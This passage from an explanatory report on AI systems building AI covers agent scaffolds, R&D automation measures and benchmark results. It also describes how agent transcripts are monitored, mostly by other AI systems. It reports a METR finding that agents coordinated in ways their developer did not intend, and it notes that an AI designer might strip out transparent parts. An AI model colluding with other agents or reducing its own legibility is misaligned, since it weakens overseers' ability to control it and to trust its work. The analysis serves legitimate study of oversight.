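A failed job counts as zero, so one or two failures account for much of the gap in some comparisons. Still, which scaffold is better depends on the model, so a designer who replaces the model has to test the whole system again, even if the scaffold stays the same.

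### Reading what the agents write

Agents in a scaffold usually cooperate by exchanging messages in ordinary language, which are easier to inspect than activations. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents had acted together in ways their developer did not intend, even though people could read their messages.

The volume of text is also an obstacle. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. A monitor checks each action before the agent carries it out. A separate system reviews the records afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the system flags one or two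 transcripts in every 1,000. These figures imply that people see at most about one transcript in a million through this route. Oversight of the explicit agents therefore depends mostly on other AI systems.

### How much of the work AI systems do

Anthropic's agents are part of a broader shift towards AI systems building AI. The company measures this shift on a scale from Epoch AI, a research organisation, that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (full autonomy). At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief request while a person supervises. Mint reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area Anthropic measured.

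Anthropic rates its own work, using Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today notes that there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks. Progress also doesn't necessarily speed up in proportion to AI's share of the work, and Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace.

Outside researchers doubt how well anyone can measure the speed-up. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* questioned the survey evidence in an earlier Anthropic report, which covered models up to Opus 4.6, because well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get. It added that AI could greatly accelerate research before automating all of it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) warns that existing data, mainly benchmark scores, may not reflect automation in practice. It proposes tracking other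 measures, such as the share of research spending that goes to capital.

AI systems have become good at repeating research that people have done. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that they reproduced about 20% of the results in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. Open-ended research is harder to test because there is no published result to match. Agents might do all the engineering for a new question and still reach conclusions that experts would reject.

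The more recent results from Zhou and colleagues cover six jobs, each with a fixed goal and a numerical score. Claude Opus 5.5, working in Claude Code, equalled or beat the human-built software on all six, with an average score of 1.25, while the other ten combinations of model and scaffold averaged 0.60. In one job, the agent had 12 hours and four processors to train a language model from scratch. The best model had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters, so the experiment was far smaller than the training of a leading model.

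In another job, agents had six hours to write a coding scaffold using only Python's standard library. Opus 5.5's scaffold scored 0.468 and Claude Code scored 0.438. Opus 5.5's scaffold led only because it fixed three of six bugs while Claude Code fixed two, and Claude Code did better on the other tasks. With one fewer fix, Opus 5.5's scaffold would have scored about 0.40. An AI system can evidently write a competitive system of this kind, but this result is weak evidence that it can write a better one.

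### Why most successors come from training

Scaffolds are much easier to change than weights, yet developers still make a new generation of AI mainly by training it. A scaffold organises abilities that the model already has. It could not give GPT-3.5 the scientific knowledge it lacked, and o3-mini did better on hard questions without a scaffold. Replacing the model with explicit rules would require someone to write down the knowledge of language and the world that it gained in training. The programmers of MYCIN wrote such rules for a narrow area of medicine, but nobody has done so for general ability.

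The designer of a trained successor writes down parts of the design, including the architecture, the data and the training objective. In one job from Zhou and colleagues, agents gave a small language model extra training to prepare it for a final stage of training by reward. Opus 5.5 took 97% of the training text from worked reasoning. The resulting model scored 0.319, compared with 0.175 for one trained on a mixture people chose. Anyone can read that choice of data, but it doesn't list the tendencies the model acquired. To put those tendencies in separate parts of the model, the designer would have to build the separation into the training, as gradient routing does.

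Explicit design is therefore most practical today as a layer around a trained model, where it can control permissions, spending and how the system combines several answers. That layer, or scaffold, needs its own checks. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues argue that auditors should track changes to the scaffold as well as to the model, because new tools and new ways of dividing up tasks can extend what a frozen model does.

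Better training can also make explicit parts less useful. On the visual puzzles, the automatically written design that worked best with GPT-3.5 scored 13.7%, compared with 8.0% for the best human design. With the stronger Claude Sonnet, the same design scored 38.7%, slightly less than the 39.3% for a simple human design in which the model revises its own answers. Another automatically written design reached 48.3% with Sonnet, so a different structure still helped. An AI designer optimizing only for performance would have reason to remove explicit parts that a new model no longer needed.

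Changing what the search rewards could alter that incentive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* suggests that a self-improving system might make itself more transparent if transparency were part of its evaluation. In one possible test, a person would use the code to predict what happens when someone changes one agent's instructions or budget. The design would score higher the closer her prediction came to the measured result.
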